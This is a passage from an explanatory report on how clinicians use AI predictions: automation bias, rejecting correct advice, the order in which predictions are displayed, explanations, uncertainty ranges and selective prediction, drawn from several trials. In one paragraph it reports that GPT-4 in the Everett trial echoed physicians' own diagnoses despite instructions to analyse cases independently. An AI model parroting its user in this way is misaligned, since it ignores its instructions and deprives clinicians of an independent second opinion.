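| All readings | 100% | 87.2% | 96.4% |

Relying on the AI raised clinicians' accuracy by 11 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 10 points when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy rose substantially because the AI was right ten times as often as it was wrong.

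The 45.5% is a share of the errors that clinicians still made with the AI, not of the roughly 1,020 they made without it. The share is large partly because the AI removed so many other errors. Some of the 132 changes were probably ordinary inconsistency, since people who read the same scan twice don't always give the same answer. In about 64 readings, clinicians went from wrong to right even though the AI diagnosis was wrong, so the net loss on the scans that the AI misread was nearer 70 readings than 132.

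The clinicians the AI misled most were also the ones it helped most. Orthopaedic doctors without sports medicine training changed a right answer to a wrong one on an average of 4.5 scans, and a wrong answer to a right one on 36.1. For sports medicine experts, the averages were 1.6 and 4.4. The non-specialists therefore gained eight corrections for each error the AI introduced, compared with about three for the experts. A hospital that restricted the tool to experts to limit automation bias would have lost most of its benefit.

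The non-specialists also read faster with the AI, taking 8.9 seconds per scan instead of 16.1, while the experts' time hardly changed. This fits the idea that people put in less effort when a machine has already given an answer, although a faster reading is just as good if the answer is right.

Before the test, the researchers had shown the clinicians examples of the AI's mistakes and warned them not to depend on it when its stated confidence was low. The clinicians still erred most often when its confidence was low, and the researchers proposed hiding such outputs. In interviews afterwards, the clinicians denied that the AI had misled them. A hospital therefore can't measure its automation bias by asking its staff. The experiment shares some of the limits of the mammogram studies, since the participants examined no patients and answered one narrow question 200 times. Two of the researchers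 also worked for a company that develops medical AI.

### Electrocardiograms and unnecessary treatment

Doctors were correcting computers long before hospitals used machine learning. Many electrocardiogram (ECG) machines, which record the heart's electrical activity, print their own interpretation on the tracing. A doctor then confirms or edits it, a step known as over-reading. Much as on a modern review screen, the machine's interpretation comes first and stands unless a doctor changes it.

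Schwartz and colleagues cite a study of ECGs that a computer had wrongly diagnosed as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can lead to a stroke. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases, patients received unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm or prevent blood clots.

This evidence is more valuable than another simulation because the errors reached patients. Doctors caught three out of four wrong readings, a more moderate result than in the mammogram experiment. An ECG is fairly quick to check, since the tracing is on the same page as the computer's interpretation, and doctors have known for decades that the interpretation can be wrong. But the figure covers only cases in which the computer wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation. It doesn't measure how often doctors missed atrial fibrillation because the computer had missed it, or how often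 they changed a correct reading to a wrong one.

### Erroneous advice from a language model

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested whether trained physicians would resist bad advice from a large language model. Their preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on how such models work and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases.

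Three physicians scored the participants' reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. Scores averaged 84.9% in the group with unaltered advice and 73.3% in the group with flawed advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The participants' leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages understate the effect, because the advice was sound in half of the flawed group's cases. If the two groups did equally well on those three cases, the unadjusted gap of 11.6 points implies a gap of about 23 points on the three with errors. Consulting the model was also optional, and only about 70% of the physicians in each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The others presumably avoided most of the harm.

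The trial could not show whether training works, though it is sometimes taken as proof that it doesn't. Every participant had taken the course, and untrained physicians might have done worse. No group worked without the model either, so the trial again compares good advice with bad advice, rather than bad advice with none. It does show that a 20-hour course is not enough by itself to protect physicians. Explanations are not a dependable remedy either. JAMA's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) summarises a randomised survey in which explanations drawn on the image did not offset the harm from biased models.

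### Rejecting correct predictions

Fewer experiments have studied the opposite of automation bias, although it can make a good model useless. In *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, five radiology societies call it algorithmic aversion and describe both as risks when people work with AI.

Marwaha, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions*, argue that physicians' rejection of correct predictions is built into the use of any model that outperforms them. A model can improve a physician's decisions only when she is wrong and its output conflicts with what she believes. Marwaha and colleagues maintain that physicians do not know how to use such conflicting information, even when it would lead them to the right answer. If so, the system has to change the physician's mind as well as make an accurate recommendation. Their argument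 does not measure how often physicians reject correct predictions.

The arithmetic behind it is simple. Leave out the cases in which the clinician and the model are both right or both wrong, since these add equally to the accuracy of each. What remains is

model's accuracy − clinician's accuracy = share of cases where only the model is right − share where only the clinician is right

In the knee experiment, only the AI was right in 10.7% of readings and only the unaided clinician in 7.0%. The difference, 3.7 points, is the AI's lead over the clinicians (90.9% against 87.2%). A clinician who never gave way would have stayed at 87.2%, and one who always gave way would have reached 90.9%. Someone who sided with the right party every time would have reached 97.9%. At 96.4%, the actual clinicians came remarkably close to this ceiling. They ended up right in about 97% of the readings on which only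 the AI had been right, so they rarely rejected a correct diagnosis. (A few of these they would probably have got right on a second reading anyway.)

That result counts against the general claim that physicians can't use output that conflicts with their own view. But the conditions were favourable, because the clinicians could look at the scan again, the question had a definite answer, and they weren't seeing a patient about whom they had already formed an opinion.

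Access to GPT-4 did not clearly improve physicians' open-ended diagnosis. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through difficult written cases with conventional resources alone or with GPT-4 as well. The median score was 74% without the model and 76% with it, and the adjusted difference of 2 points could plausibly range from a loss of 4 to a gain of 8. GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the same cases, so the physicians who used it missed most of the improvement it could have offered.

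Physicians may have rejected correct advice, but the researchers also suggested that they wrote poor prompts or held on to their first list of diagnoses. The researchers tested none of these explanations. In the Pakistan trial, physicians received finished recommendations and followed many of them, including wrong ones, whereas Goh's participants had to prompt the model themselves. How physicians receive advice may influence them as much as their general trust in AI does, but the two trials differ in too many other ways to settle the point.

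There is little data from live use on clinicians rejecting correct predictions, because someone has to establish later that the prediction was right. The closest evidence is from Johns Hopkins, where clinicians dismissed 29% of alerts for treated sepsis patients. But we can't tell from dismissals alone whether a clinician distrusted the model or considered its prediction and found it unconvincing.

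### Weight of advice

When the model gives a number, researchers can measure how far a clinician moves towards it. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (model's estimate − first estimate)

Suppose a doctor puts a patient's risk of dying within 30 days at 20%. The model then gives 60%, and she settles on 50%. She has moved 30 of the 40 points between her estimate and the model's, so the weight of advice is 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75. A weight of 0 means she kept her own estimate, and a weight of 1 means she adopted the model's. The weight is below 0 if she moves away from the model's estimate and above 1 if she goes past it.

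A high weight is not in itself a sign of automation bias. It does harm only when the model is wrong, or more exactly, when moving towards the model takes the doctor further from the truth. The death rate in a group of patients shows when that happens. Take a large group of invented patients for whom doctors started at 20%, the model gave 60% and the doctors settled on 50%:

| Patients who died | Error of the first estimate | Error of the final estimate | Best weight of advice |
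|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 points | 10 points | 1 |
| 40% | 20 points | 10 points | 0.5 |
| 20% | 0 points | 30 points | 0 |

The doctors gave the model a weight of 0.75 in every row. Where 60% of the patients died, they should have given it more. Where 40% died, they moved too far toward the model's estimate, but their final estimate was still closer to the actual death rate than their first. The model made their estimate worse only where 20% died. Adjusting toward the model improved their estimate if the death rate was above 35%, which is halfway between their first and final estimates.

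The measure is undefined when the doctor's first estimate equals the model's, and it becomes erratic when the two are close. If the doctor starts at 58%, the model gives 60% and she ends at 62%, the weight is 2, though her estimate has moved only four percentage points. Averages can also mislead, because a doctor who adopts half of the model's estimates outright and ignores the other half has the same average weight, 0.5, as one who always moves halfway to the model's estimate.

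The weight also does not show why a clinician changed their judgement. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents who changed a mammogram's category after seeing the AI's output said that in some cases it had pointed out a finding they had overlooked, and in others they trusted it more than their own first judgement. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. A resident who looks again and sees a lesion is using the AI well, but changing the category on trust alone gives no protection if the AI is wrong.

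Weight of advice can be measured only if the screen asks for the clinician's estimate before showing the prediction, and most deployed review screens show the prediction first. For yes-or-no answers, the nearest equivalent is how often clinicians who disagreed with the model switch to its answer. This rate is informative only if researchers calculate it separately for right and wrong predictions. Among the knee readings on which either the AI or the unaided clinician was right, but not both, the final answer matched the AI's in 68%. The rate was 97% when the AI was right and 24% when it was wrong.

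## Deciding when the prediction appears and what is shown with it

Measuring the weight of advice requires asking for the clinician's estimate before showing her the prediction. This takes time, and changes how she uses the prediction and what the hospital can learn from her answer. Designers can choose among three basic orders of display.

### Three orders of display

In the simplest order, the prediction appears from the start, next to the patient's data, and the clinician enters one answer. This is usually the quickest order because it has no extra step. It also carries the greatest risk that she will anchor on the model, since people tend to stay close to the first figure or opinion they see. When she agrees with the model, nobody can tell from the record whether she would have given the same answer alone.

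In the second order, she reads the data without the prediction and records a judgement. The screen then reveals the prediction, and she keeps her answer or changes it. The model can't influence her first answer, although she may now anchor on that answer instead. She has to answer twice, but the hospital gets three values for each patient: her first answer, the model's and her final one. (The first is useful only if she can't edit it after the prediction appears.)

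*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* shows what these three values can reveal. Ear specialists and residents made 1,300 assessments of ear images, and their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499. They switched to the AI's diagnosis in 395 of these (79%), and were right in 379 of the 395. Across all 1,300 assessments, they corrected 384 errors after seeing the AI's diagnosis and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. In 33 of those 46, the clinician's correct first diagnosis had matched the AI's, so at most 13 of the new errors came from adopting the AI's diagnosis.

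The third order hides the prediction until the clinician clicks a button to request it. This takes almost no time when she doesn't request it. She may well have formed a view before clicking, but the interface doesn't require her to enter it and doesn't record it. The log records who requested the prediction and when. However, clinicians probably request it more often for difficult patients, so comparing cases with and without a request would partly measure how difficult the cases were. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI in cancer pathology, lists a related design in which pathologists switch the AI's marks on a slide on and off.

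Showing predictions only on request is a poor choice for early warnings, because a doctor who does not suspect sepsis has no reason to ask about it. The Johns Hopkins sepsis system shows the alert from the start but the reasons for it only on request.

Alerts and worklists create a similar difficulty for recording a judgement first, because they reveal the prediction. Mayo's specialists knew that every patient on their screen had one of the week's 40 highest scores, so hiding the scores would not have made their first judgements independent of the model. To make them independent, the hospital would have needed to mix in patients the model had not flagged, without telling reviewers which were which.

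### An early test with veterinary radiologists

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the first two orders. Nineteen veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars read X-rays of 40 dogs and decided whether each of 33 findings was present. An AI tool estimated the likelihood of each finding and marked those at 60% or more with a red triangle. Eleven radiologists saw this output from the start. The other eight recorded provisional diagnoses before clicking a button to reveal the output, and could then revise them. The researchers counted a finding as present if at least half of 10 to 13 experts had marked it, and they chose many images on which those experts had disagreed.

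The final diagnoses matched the AI on 91% of findings when it came first and 89% when it came second. Those figures say little, because the AI flagged only 11% of findings, and a radiologist who marked nothing at all would also have matched it 89% of the time. More specific measures separate the two groups better:

| | AI from the start | AI after a first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged findings that radiologists marked | 71% | 65% |
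| The same, for critical findings | 67% | 65% |
| The same, for non-critical findings | 76% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Images for which radiologists found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

(The two accuracy rows cover only findings on which the researchers expected experts to agree.)

The 60% threshold let the researchers test for anchoring, because findings just below and just above it had nearly the same AI confidence, but only those above got a triangle. When radiologists saw the AI's output first, they marked 20% of the findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above, a rise of 28 points. When they saw it second, they marked 25% and 40%, a rise of 15 points. Those who saw it second had answered before any triangle appeared and seldom revised their answers, so part of the 15-point rise probably came from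 the findings themselves. The 13-point difference between the two rises is therefore a better estimate of the extra influence of an early triangle than the full 28 points.

Clinicians who answer before seeing the AI's prediction vary widely in how often they then change their answers. Radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, including about 5% of those that disagreed with the AI, while the ear clinicians, who also answered first, switched in 79% of disagreements. This may be partly because the ear clinicians had a single diagnosis to reconsider, whereas the radiologists had to reopen a list of 33.

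Judging first made the radiologists less likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong. If every error counts equally, showing the prediction from the start gives better results when

share of predictions that are right × gain when right > share that are wrong × loss when wrong

In the table, the gain is 2 points and the loss is 4, so the AI would have to be right more than two-thirds of the time for showing its prediction first to raise overall accuracy. It was right on 94% of all findings, which is consistent with the slightly higher overall accuracy of the group that saw it first (91% against 90%). With so few participants, both differences could be due to chance. A hospital can still apply the formula to its own figures, and the AI would have to be right more often if following a wrong prediction does more harm than failing to follow a correct one.

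Answering first did not measurably slow the radiologists down. The two groups averaged 189 and 191 seconds per image, though individual speeds varied so much that a real difference could have gone unnoticed. Those who answered first often spent very little time on the AI's output. They still felt slowed down, and rated the AI's help with speed at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.2 in the other group.

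When radiologists marked a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, those who had seen its output from the start also wanted a colleague's opinion more often (22% of cases, against 9% in the other group). Fogliato and colleagues took this as a sign that the first group considered the AI's advice more seriously, but the percentages are imprecise.

The sliders radiologists used to estimate likelihood started at 0%, and about three-quarters of the estimates stayed there. The researchers couldn't tell whether a radiologist had firmly judged a finding absent or had never touched the slider. A field for a first judgement should start empty to avoid this ambiguity.

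The experiment is limited as a guide to hospital practice. The radiologists had one image per dog and no history, and their answers had no effect on treatment. The AI also reported findings on an image, which a reader can look at again, rather than the risk of a future event.

### Newer trials of order

Later trials with physicians do not agree on which order is better. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), a preprint, randomised 70 American physicians to receive a customised version of GPT-4 either before or after working through written cases themselves. Physicians who saw the AI first scored 85% on average, and those who saw it second scored 82%. The adjusted difference was 3 points, with a plausible range from 2 points worse to 8 points better for the AI-first group. That group did about 9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps, the part of the score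 closest to clinical action.

Both groups beat the 75% that physicians scored with conventional resources. This baseline came from the AI-second group's first answers, so some of that group's improvement may come from taking a second look at the case. When physicians reconsidered, their scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. The AI-second group took 688 seconds per case and the AI-first group took 631, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant when the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the procedure.

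The trial used the same cases as an earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, in which access to standard GPT-4 brought no clear benefit. The new version listed where its assessment agreed and disagreed with the physician's. This comparison may have helped, but the new participants also had more experience with such tools.

Everett and colleagues found that asking the physician first unexpectedly influenced the AI's answer. Participants pasted their answers into the AI along with the case, and it tended to repeat them despite instructions to analyse the case independently. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when it was given them and 3% when it was not. This repetition makes the AI much less useful as a second opinion. Designers can prevent it by sending the model only the case and storing the clinician's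 judgement separately. A conventional risk score avoids the problem as long as the clinician's answer is not one of its inputs.

*Designing AI-Based Work Processes* reports the opposite result on quality. Physicians made diagnoses with no AI advice, with advice shown alongside the clinical information, or with advice shown after an initial diagnosis. Accuracy and calibration (how well confidence matches accuracy) were best when the advice came after the initial diagnosis and worst without advice. The physicians thought aloud as they worked. Those who diagnosed first examined the clinical information more thoroughly and were better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. They also gained more from good advice that contradicted them, unlike the veterinary radiologists, who mostly did not change their answers.

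Clinicians who make their own judgment before seeing the prediction can still show automation bias. In the preprint *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians occasionally abandoned a correct initial diagnosis for an incorrect AI suggestion.

Outside medicine, *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* describes an experiment that randomised 240 trainee teachers to judge first, see the recommendation first or work without AI. Judging first offered some protection against misleading advice. This kind of result is hard to interpret because participants who judged first had to produce an answer, commit to it and then review it. The benefit could come from any of these steps as well as from the order.

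The evidence on time is less contradictory than the evidence on accuracy. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a meta-analysis of studies of radiologists looking for lung nodules on CT scans, found that AI marks added about 78 seconds per scan when they appeared after a first reading and saved about 11 seconds when they appeared from the start. Neither change was statistically significant. Even so, ward staff with 40 predictions to review would spend 52 extra minutes if each took 78 seconds longer.

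### Making clinicians think before accepting

Asking for a judgement first is one form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept an output. Researchers have also tried showing the output only on request and deliberately making users wait for it. Fogliato and colleagues summarise earlier work in which such steps improved performance and reduced reliance on the AI, but took longer. In one of these experiments, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos found in 2021 that people who had to decide first relied less on wrong advice. The participants were lay people, so the effect may differ in size for clinicians.

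Users tend to dislike these steps. Cognitive forcing reduced people's trust in the AI and their willingness to work with it, and the veterinary radiologists who answered first were, on average, less keen to use the tool at work. A hospital might accept some irritation in return for better decisions. But if staff start typing any number to get past the first screen, the step delays them without making them think, and the recorded judgements become worthless.

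A lighter version requires extra work only in the cases where it matters. Fogliato and colleagues suggest showing the AI's output from the start and asking for a written reason, or a second radiologist, when someone disagrees with a confident output about a critical finding. This saves time but makes agreeing easier than disagreeing, which is the wrong incentive if automation bias is the main concern. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* describes another design, in which participants answered first and saw the AI's advice only when it contradicted them. On a ward, this would spare clinicians a second step whenever they and the model agreed, but it would not catch errors they shared.

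### Whether explanations expose errors

Designers often add explanations to predictions, hoping to help clinicians notice when the model's reasoning is wrong. The randomised survey that JAMA published in 2023 tested whether this works. It gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, some with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for instance to predict pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. The explanations highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the prediction, so an attentive clinician could in principle see that the model was relying on the wrong areas.

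Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73% accurate. Biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points when shown alone and by 9.1 when shown with explanations, a small difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations also made little difference when the model was unbiased. Its predictions raised accuracy by 2.9 points alone and by 4.4 with explanations.

Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, studied a tool closer to the risk models that hospitals use. It helps staff decide whether to admit cancer patients who have COVID-19. Twenty-three healthcare professionals judged five invented patients using only the tool's score and recommendation, then five more with a chart of the factors behind the score and a plot of past patients added. The explanations did not significantly change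 their trust, satisfaction or understanding. The researchers saw signs that the explanations reduced automation bias and helped in ambiguous cases, but some participants relied on the model more or used the explanation to confirm what they already thought.

Two of the ten cases show a basic weakness of such charts. The tool would have wrongly sent both patients home because it assessed the severity of COVID-19 but not emergencies caused by cancer treatment. A chart of contributing factors ranks only the factors the model uses, so it can't show that the model should also have included a recent course of chemotherapy.

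Similar past cases may be more useful. *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (2021) describes a screen for classifying single heartbeats on an ECG as normal or as one of three kinds of abnormal beat. For each new beat, it showed the 50 training examples that the model treated as most similar and how many belonged to each class. Users could overlay these examples. If 30 belonged to one abnormal class and 20 were normal, a doctor could look for the feature that separated the two groups and check whether her patient's beat had it. Users could also stretch, compress, amplify or dampen part of the signal and see whether the prediction changed as they expected.

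Eleven physicians and three medical students tried three versions, with 12 beats in each. The comparison version gave a probability and highlighted the parts of the beat that most influenced the model.

| What the screen showed | Agreement with correct predictions | Agreement with wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted regions | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Similar past cases | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Similar past cases and input editor | 0.67 | 0.50 |

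When participants saw highlighted regions as an explanation, they agreed with wrong predictions slightly more often than with correct ones. Some reversed their first assessment and looked for features that would justify the model's mistake. When they saw similar cases, they agreed less often with wrong predictions and still accepted the correct ones.

However, each participant saw only four wrong predictions per version, so the fall from 0.73 to 0.48 is a difference of about one heartbeat per participant. Participants who did not agree had often asked for more information instead of naming the right class, which helps on a ward only if clinicians have time to follow up. The editor always came last, so practice may have affected its result. The researchers had also designed the screens and recruited participants through their own contacts.

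The two studies conflict less than they first appear to. In both, highlighting regions of an image or signal did little to expose errors, and JAMA's survey did not test showing similar cases. For a mortality score, the equivalent display would be a group of similar past patients and the share who died. It would still have the model's blind spots, because the model determines which patients count as similar.

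### Uncertainty and the age of the data

In the survey by Wysocki and colleagues, 22 of the 23 participants wanted to know how uncertain a recommendation was, slightly more than the 20 who wanted the contributing factors. A risk score already expresses one kind of uncertainty, the chance that the outcome will occur, but it doesn't show how precise that estimate is. Suppose two patients each have a predicted 30% risk of death. The first has a full set of recent results and a plausible range of 25% to 35%, while the second has hardly any results and a range of 10% to 60%. A clinician has much more reason to adjust the second patient's score.

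It is unclear whether such ranges improve decisions. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a scoping review, found only two studies that showed clinicians how certain the AI was. In one, this information improved diagnosis overall, but clinicians did worse when the displayed certainty was high, possibly because they stopped checking. In the other, explanations of low-certainty recommendations helped experts but not non-experts.

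Displayed uncertainty can also make people too cautious. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* reports a randomised trial in which pharmacists checked whether simulated prescriptions contained the right medication. Those who saw the AI's uncertainty were more likely to reject correctly filled prescriptions that the AI had advised accepting than pharmacists who worked alone or whose AI showed no uncertainty. But pharmacists who saw the AI's advice without its uncertainty sometimes relied on it too much. A hospital testing an uncertainty display should therefore count how many correct predictions its staff reject as well as how many wrong ones they catch.

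The screen should show when the model last ran, when staff recorded the most important inputs, and which inputs are missing. Mayo's primary care model ran once a week, so a score could be up to seven days out of date. If a patient's blood pressure fell after the last run, a clinician might override the score because of the newer reading, not because she disagreed with the model. In Mayo's hospital system, the message "no troponin result found" might have alerted a doctor who could see the result in the chart that the model was missing it. None of the experiments above varied the age of the data, so the case for showing it rests on reasoning.

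### BRACE, a proposal to record confidence first

*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) combines several of these ideas in a proposed framework called BRACE (Bounded Reciprocal Adaptation for Clinician Engagement). Nobody has yet shown that it improves care. Before displaying its own list of possible diagnoses, the system prompts the clinician to enter her provisional diagnoses, the findings that would best distinguish them, and her confidence in the leading ones. It then shows its output, along with missing data and unresolved contradictions, and records how her confidence changes as evidence arrives.

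She can decline to answer, and the system then proceeds without delay. It also skips the questions when waiting could harm the patient, for example in a suspected stroke, when blood pressure is falling, or when nobody has noticed a dangerously high potassium result. These exceptions address the most serious objection to asking clinicians for their judgment first. But making the questions optional weakens the data, because busy or unsure clinicians may be the most likely to skip them.

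Greengrass is mainly concerned with how years of AI use affect clinicians. He hypothesizes that those who keep doing some of the reasoning themselves will perform better when the AI is unavailable or wrong. He also argues that clinicians will record honest doubts only if managers can't use those records to judge them, so BRACE forbids comparing individuals or using the record in employment decisions. It allows consented, de-identified data to be used for evaluation, but only in aggregate. A hospital following these rules could still calculate how far its staff as a whole shift their judgments towards the model's predictions, but could not use the record to identify individual doctors who always defer to the model.

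### Matching the order to the task

The table below applies the evidence to common review tasks. Since the trials conflict, the choices are starting points for local testing.

| Task | Time available | Suitable order |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing an emergency that staff may have missed, such as sepsis | Minutes | Prediction from the start, with the reasons one click away |
| Marking many minor findings on a scan | A few minutes per scan | Prediction from the start |
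| Working through a list of high-risk patients | A few minutes per patient | Prediction from the start, since the list already gives it away |
| Diagnosing a difficult case in a stable patient | Ten minutes or more | Judgement first, then the prediction |
| Estimating a patient's risk of death before a planned discussion | Hours or days | Judgement first, then the prediction with its range and the age of its data |
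| Settling a specific doubt about a patient already under review | Varies | Prediction on request |
| Measuring how far predictions sway clinicians | Set aside in advance | Judgement first, on a mixture of flagged and unflagged patients |

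## Choosing which predictions to show and which to send for review

Mayo's hospital model for palliative care runs about 80,000 times a day. Reviewing each score for one minute would take more than 1,300 hours a day, so clinicians will never look at most of its predictions. The hospital has to choose which ones to show them and which ones they must respond to.

### Selecting by risk or by reliability

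The simplest method is to show every patient whose predicted risk exceeds a threshold. The same cutoff applies every week, but the workload varies. A fixed-length list, such as Mayo's weekly list of 40 patients, keeps the workload constant, but the risk needed to make the list changes from week to week. If 60 patients exceed the threshold one week and 25 the next, a list of 40 leaves out 20 of them in the first week and includes 15 patients below the threshold in the second.

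Both methods direct attention to the patients at highest risk, who are not necessarily the ones the model gets wrong. A hospital can instead select uncertain cases, such as scores with a wide plausible range or scores close to the threshold, where a small correction changes what happens to the patient. Another option is to use a second model to estimate where the clinician will disagree with the first. In selective prediction, the hospital hides the outputs it considers unreliable and leaves those judgements to the clinician.

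Uncertainty is an imperfect guide to error. If a laboratory changes a code and the model no longer receives a patient's troponin results, the patient's score may be far from the threshold and still be wrong.

### When a review is worth its time

Whatever the method, a review pays for itself when

p·d·C > r + (1 − p)·f·C

Here p is the chance that the prediction is wrong, d the chance that the review catches the error, and f the chance that the review spoils a correct prediction. C is the cost of an error and r the cost of the review, both in minutes of clinician time. (For C, this means the time the hospital would give up to avoid one error.) The left side is the expected benefit of the review. The right side is the time it takes plus the expected harm from spoiling a correct prediction. Solving for p gives

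p > (r ÷ C + f) ÷ (d + f)

Suppose a review takes 2 minutes, catches 60% of errors and wrongly changes 2% of correct predictions, and each error wastes 60 minutes. Reviewing a prediction then saves time if its probability of being wrong, p, is above about 8.6%. On average, each review saves about 4.2 minutes at p = 20% and loses about 1.3 minutes at p = 5%.

| Change to the example | Review pays when p exceeds |
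|---|---|
| None | 8.6% |
| Reviewers catch 30% of errors instead of 60% | 16.7% |
| Reviewers spoil 10% of correct predictions instead of 2% | 19.0% |
| A review takes 6 minutes instead of 2 | 19.4% |

If the rate at which reviewers override correct predictions rises from 2% to 10%, the review threshold rises almost as much as it would if review time tripled. Hospitals can easily overlook these errors because the reviewer appears to be doing her job.

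The values of d and f depend on the reviewers and the screen. Experiments give a rough idea of how much they vary. The results of the knee experiment correspond to d = 0.67 and f = 0.01, so with the other values unchanged, review is worthwhile when more than 6.4% of suggestions are wrong. For the inexperienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment, d was 0.198 and f was 0.203, so review would be worthwhile only if more than 59% of suggestions were wrong. That threshold is too high, because the radiologists had to choose one exact category on a scale, but it shows that a human check can be nearly worthless.

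The rule also assumes that all errors are equally harmful, which is seldom true of a risk model. When the model flags a patient, its only possible error is a false alarm, and the reviewer can do harm only by dismissing someone who needs care. Suppose a false alarm is as bad as losing 30 minutes, and a missed patient as bad as losing 300. With the other values unchanged, reviewing a flagged patient is worthwhile when the chance of a false alarm exceeds 33%, and reviewing an unflagged patient is worthwhile when the chance that the model has missed something exceeds 1.4%.

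Even that low threshold does not justify reading every record. In the earlier invented palliative care example, with the lower threshold, the model missed 10 of 9,600 unflagged patients, or about 0.1%. Reviewing unflagged patients would be worthwhile only in a subgroup with a miss rate about 14 times as high, perhaps patients with very few recent test results. Of the flagged patients, 90% were false alarms, so reviewing them would be well worth the time.

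### Hiding unreliable predictions

Selective prediction seems to avoid part of this problem by withholding predictions that are probably wrong. The clinician can't defer to an output she never sees, and she might do better without it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* with 259 clinicians from nine American states, nearly all in hospital medicine. Several of the researchers had also run the JAMA survey on explanations.

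The cases came from 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of these or none, and each condition had its own treatment. Clinicians first judged three patients without AI. They then judged six with a model that gave a separate score for each condition, and for three of those six patients at least one score was likely to mislead. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of those scores, but still saw the patient's other scores.

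The researchers already knew the correct diagnoses and used them to decide which scores to hide. About one in ten of the hidden predictions was correct, to imitate an imperfect mechanism, but a real system would probably choose far less well. The results for the affected conditions were:

| | No AI | Misleading predictions shown | Misleading predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
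| Needed treatment but did not get it | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Got treatment without needing it | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the predictions recovered some of the lost accuracy, and the remaining gap between 55% and 62% could be due to chance. It eliminated almost all of the extra unnecessary treatment but did not reduce missed treatment, which was as common as when clinicians saw the misleading predictions and significantly more common than without AI.

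An earlier version of the paper put more weight on diagnosis, where hiding inaccurate predictions looked better. Diagnostic accuracy was 66% without AI, 56% when clinicians saw inaccurate predictions and 64% when the system hid them. Even with those predictions hidden, clinicians missed 18% more diagnoses and 35% more treatments than without AI. Both figures are relative increases, and the 35% is the rise from 31% to 42% in the table.

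Before continuing, clinicians in the selective prediction group had to confirm that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the condition. Some may still have taken it as a sign that the condition was absent. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the scores still on the screen made clinicians think more readily of the conditions those scores were for. If a patient's heart failure score is high and the pneumonia score is missing, a doctor may treat the heart failure and give pneumonia too little thought.

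The cases without AI always came first, so clinicians might have treated less as the survey went on. But that does not easily explain why missed treatments fell from 29% to 22% in both groups for the conditions where the model was mostly right. Under selective prediction, missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools in practice and by 2 points among those who had. This suggests familiarity may help, but the researchers did not test the difference for significance, and the experienced group was also older and included more physicians.

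The trial does not show that hiding predictions is a mistake. When the model was right, treatment accuracy was 77% without AI, 81% with every score visible and 83% with selective prediction. Weighting the results by how often the model was right or wrong in the 45 cases gives overall accuracies of roughly 74%, 75% and 77%. A hospital might still reject selective prediction if it left more pneumonia untreated, because overall accuracy counts missed and unnecessary treatments equally.

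Most earlier evidence for selective prediction comes from simulations, including the knee researchers' test of hiding low-confidence outputs. Wherever the system would hide a prediction, these simulations use the answers that clinicians gave on their own. They therefore assume that a clinician who reads "the model defers" behaves as if no model existed.

Under that assumption, hiding predictions would have produced a gain of 12 points on the affected conditions (from 50% to 62%), but the actual gain was 5. The expected number of missed treatments would have been 31 for every 100 patients who needed one, but there were 42. Simulations may still be useful for ruling out poor ways of choosing what to hide, but they probably overestimate the benefit and can't show whether the type of error changes.

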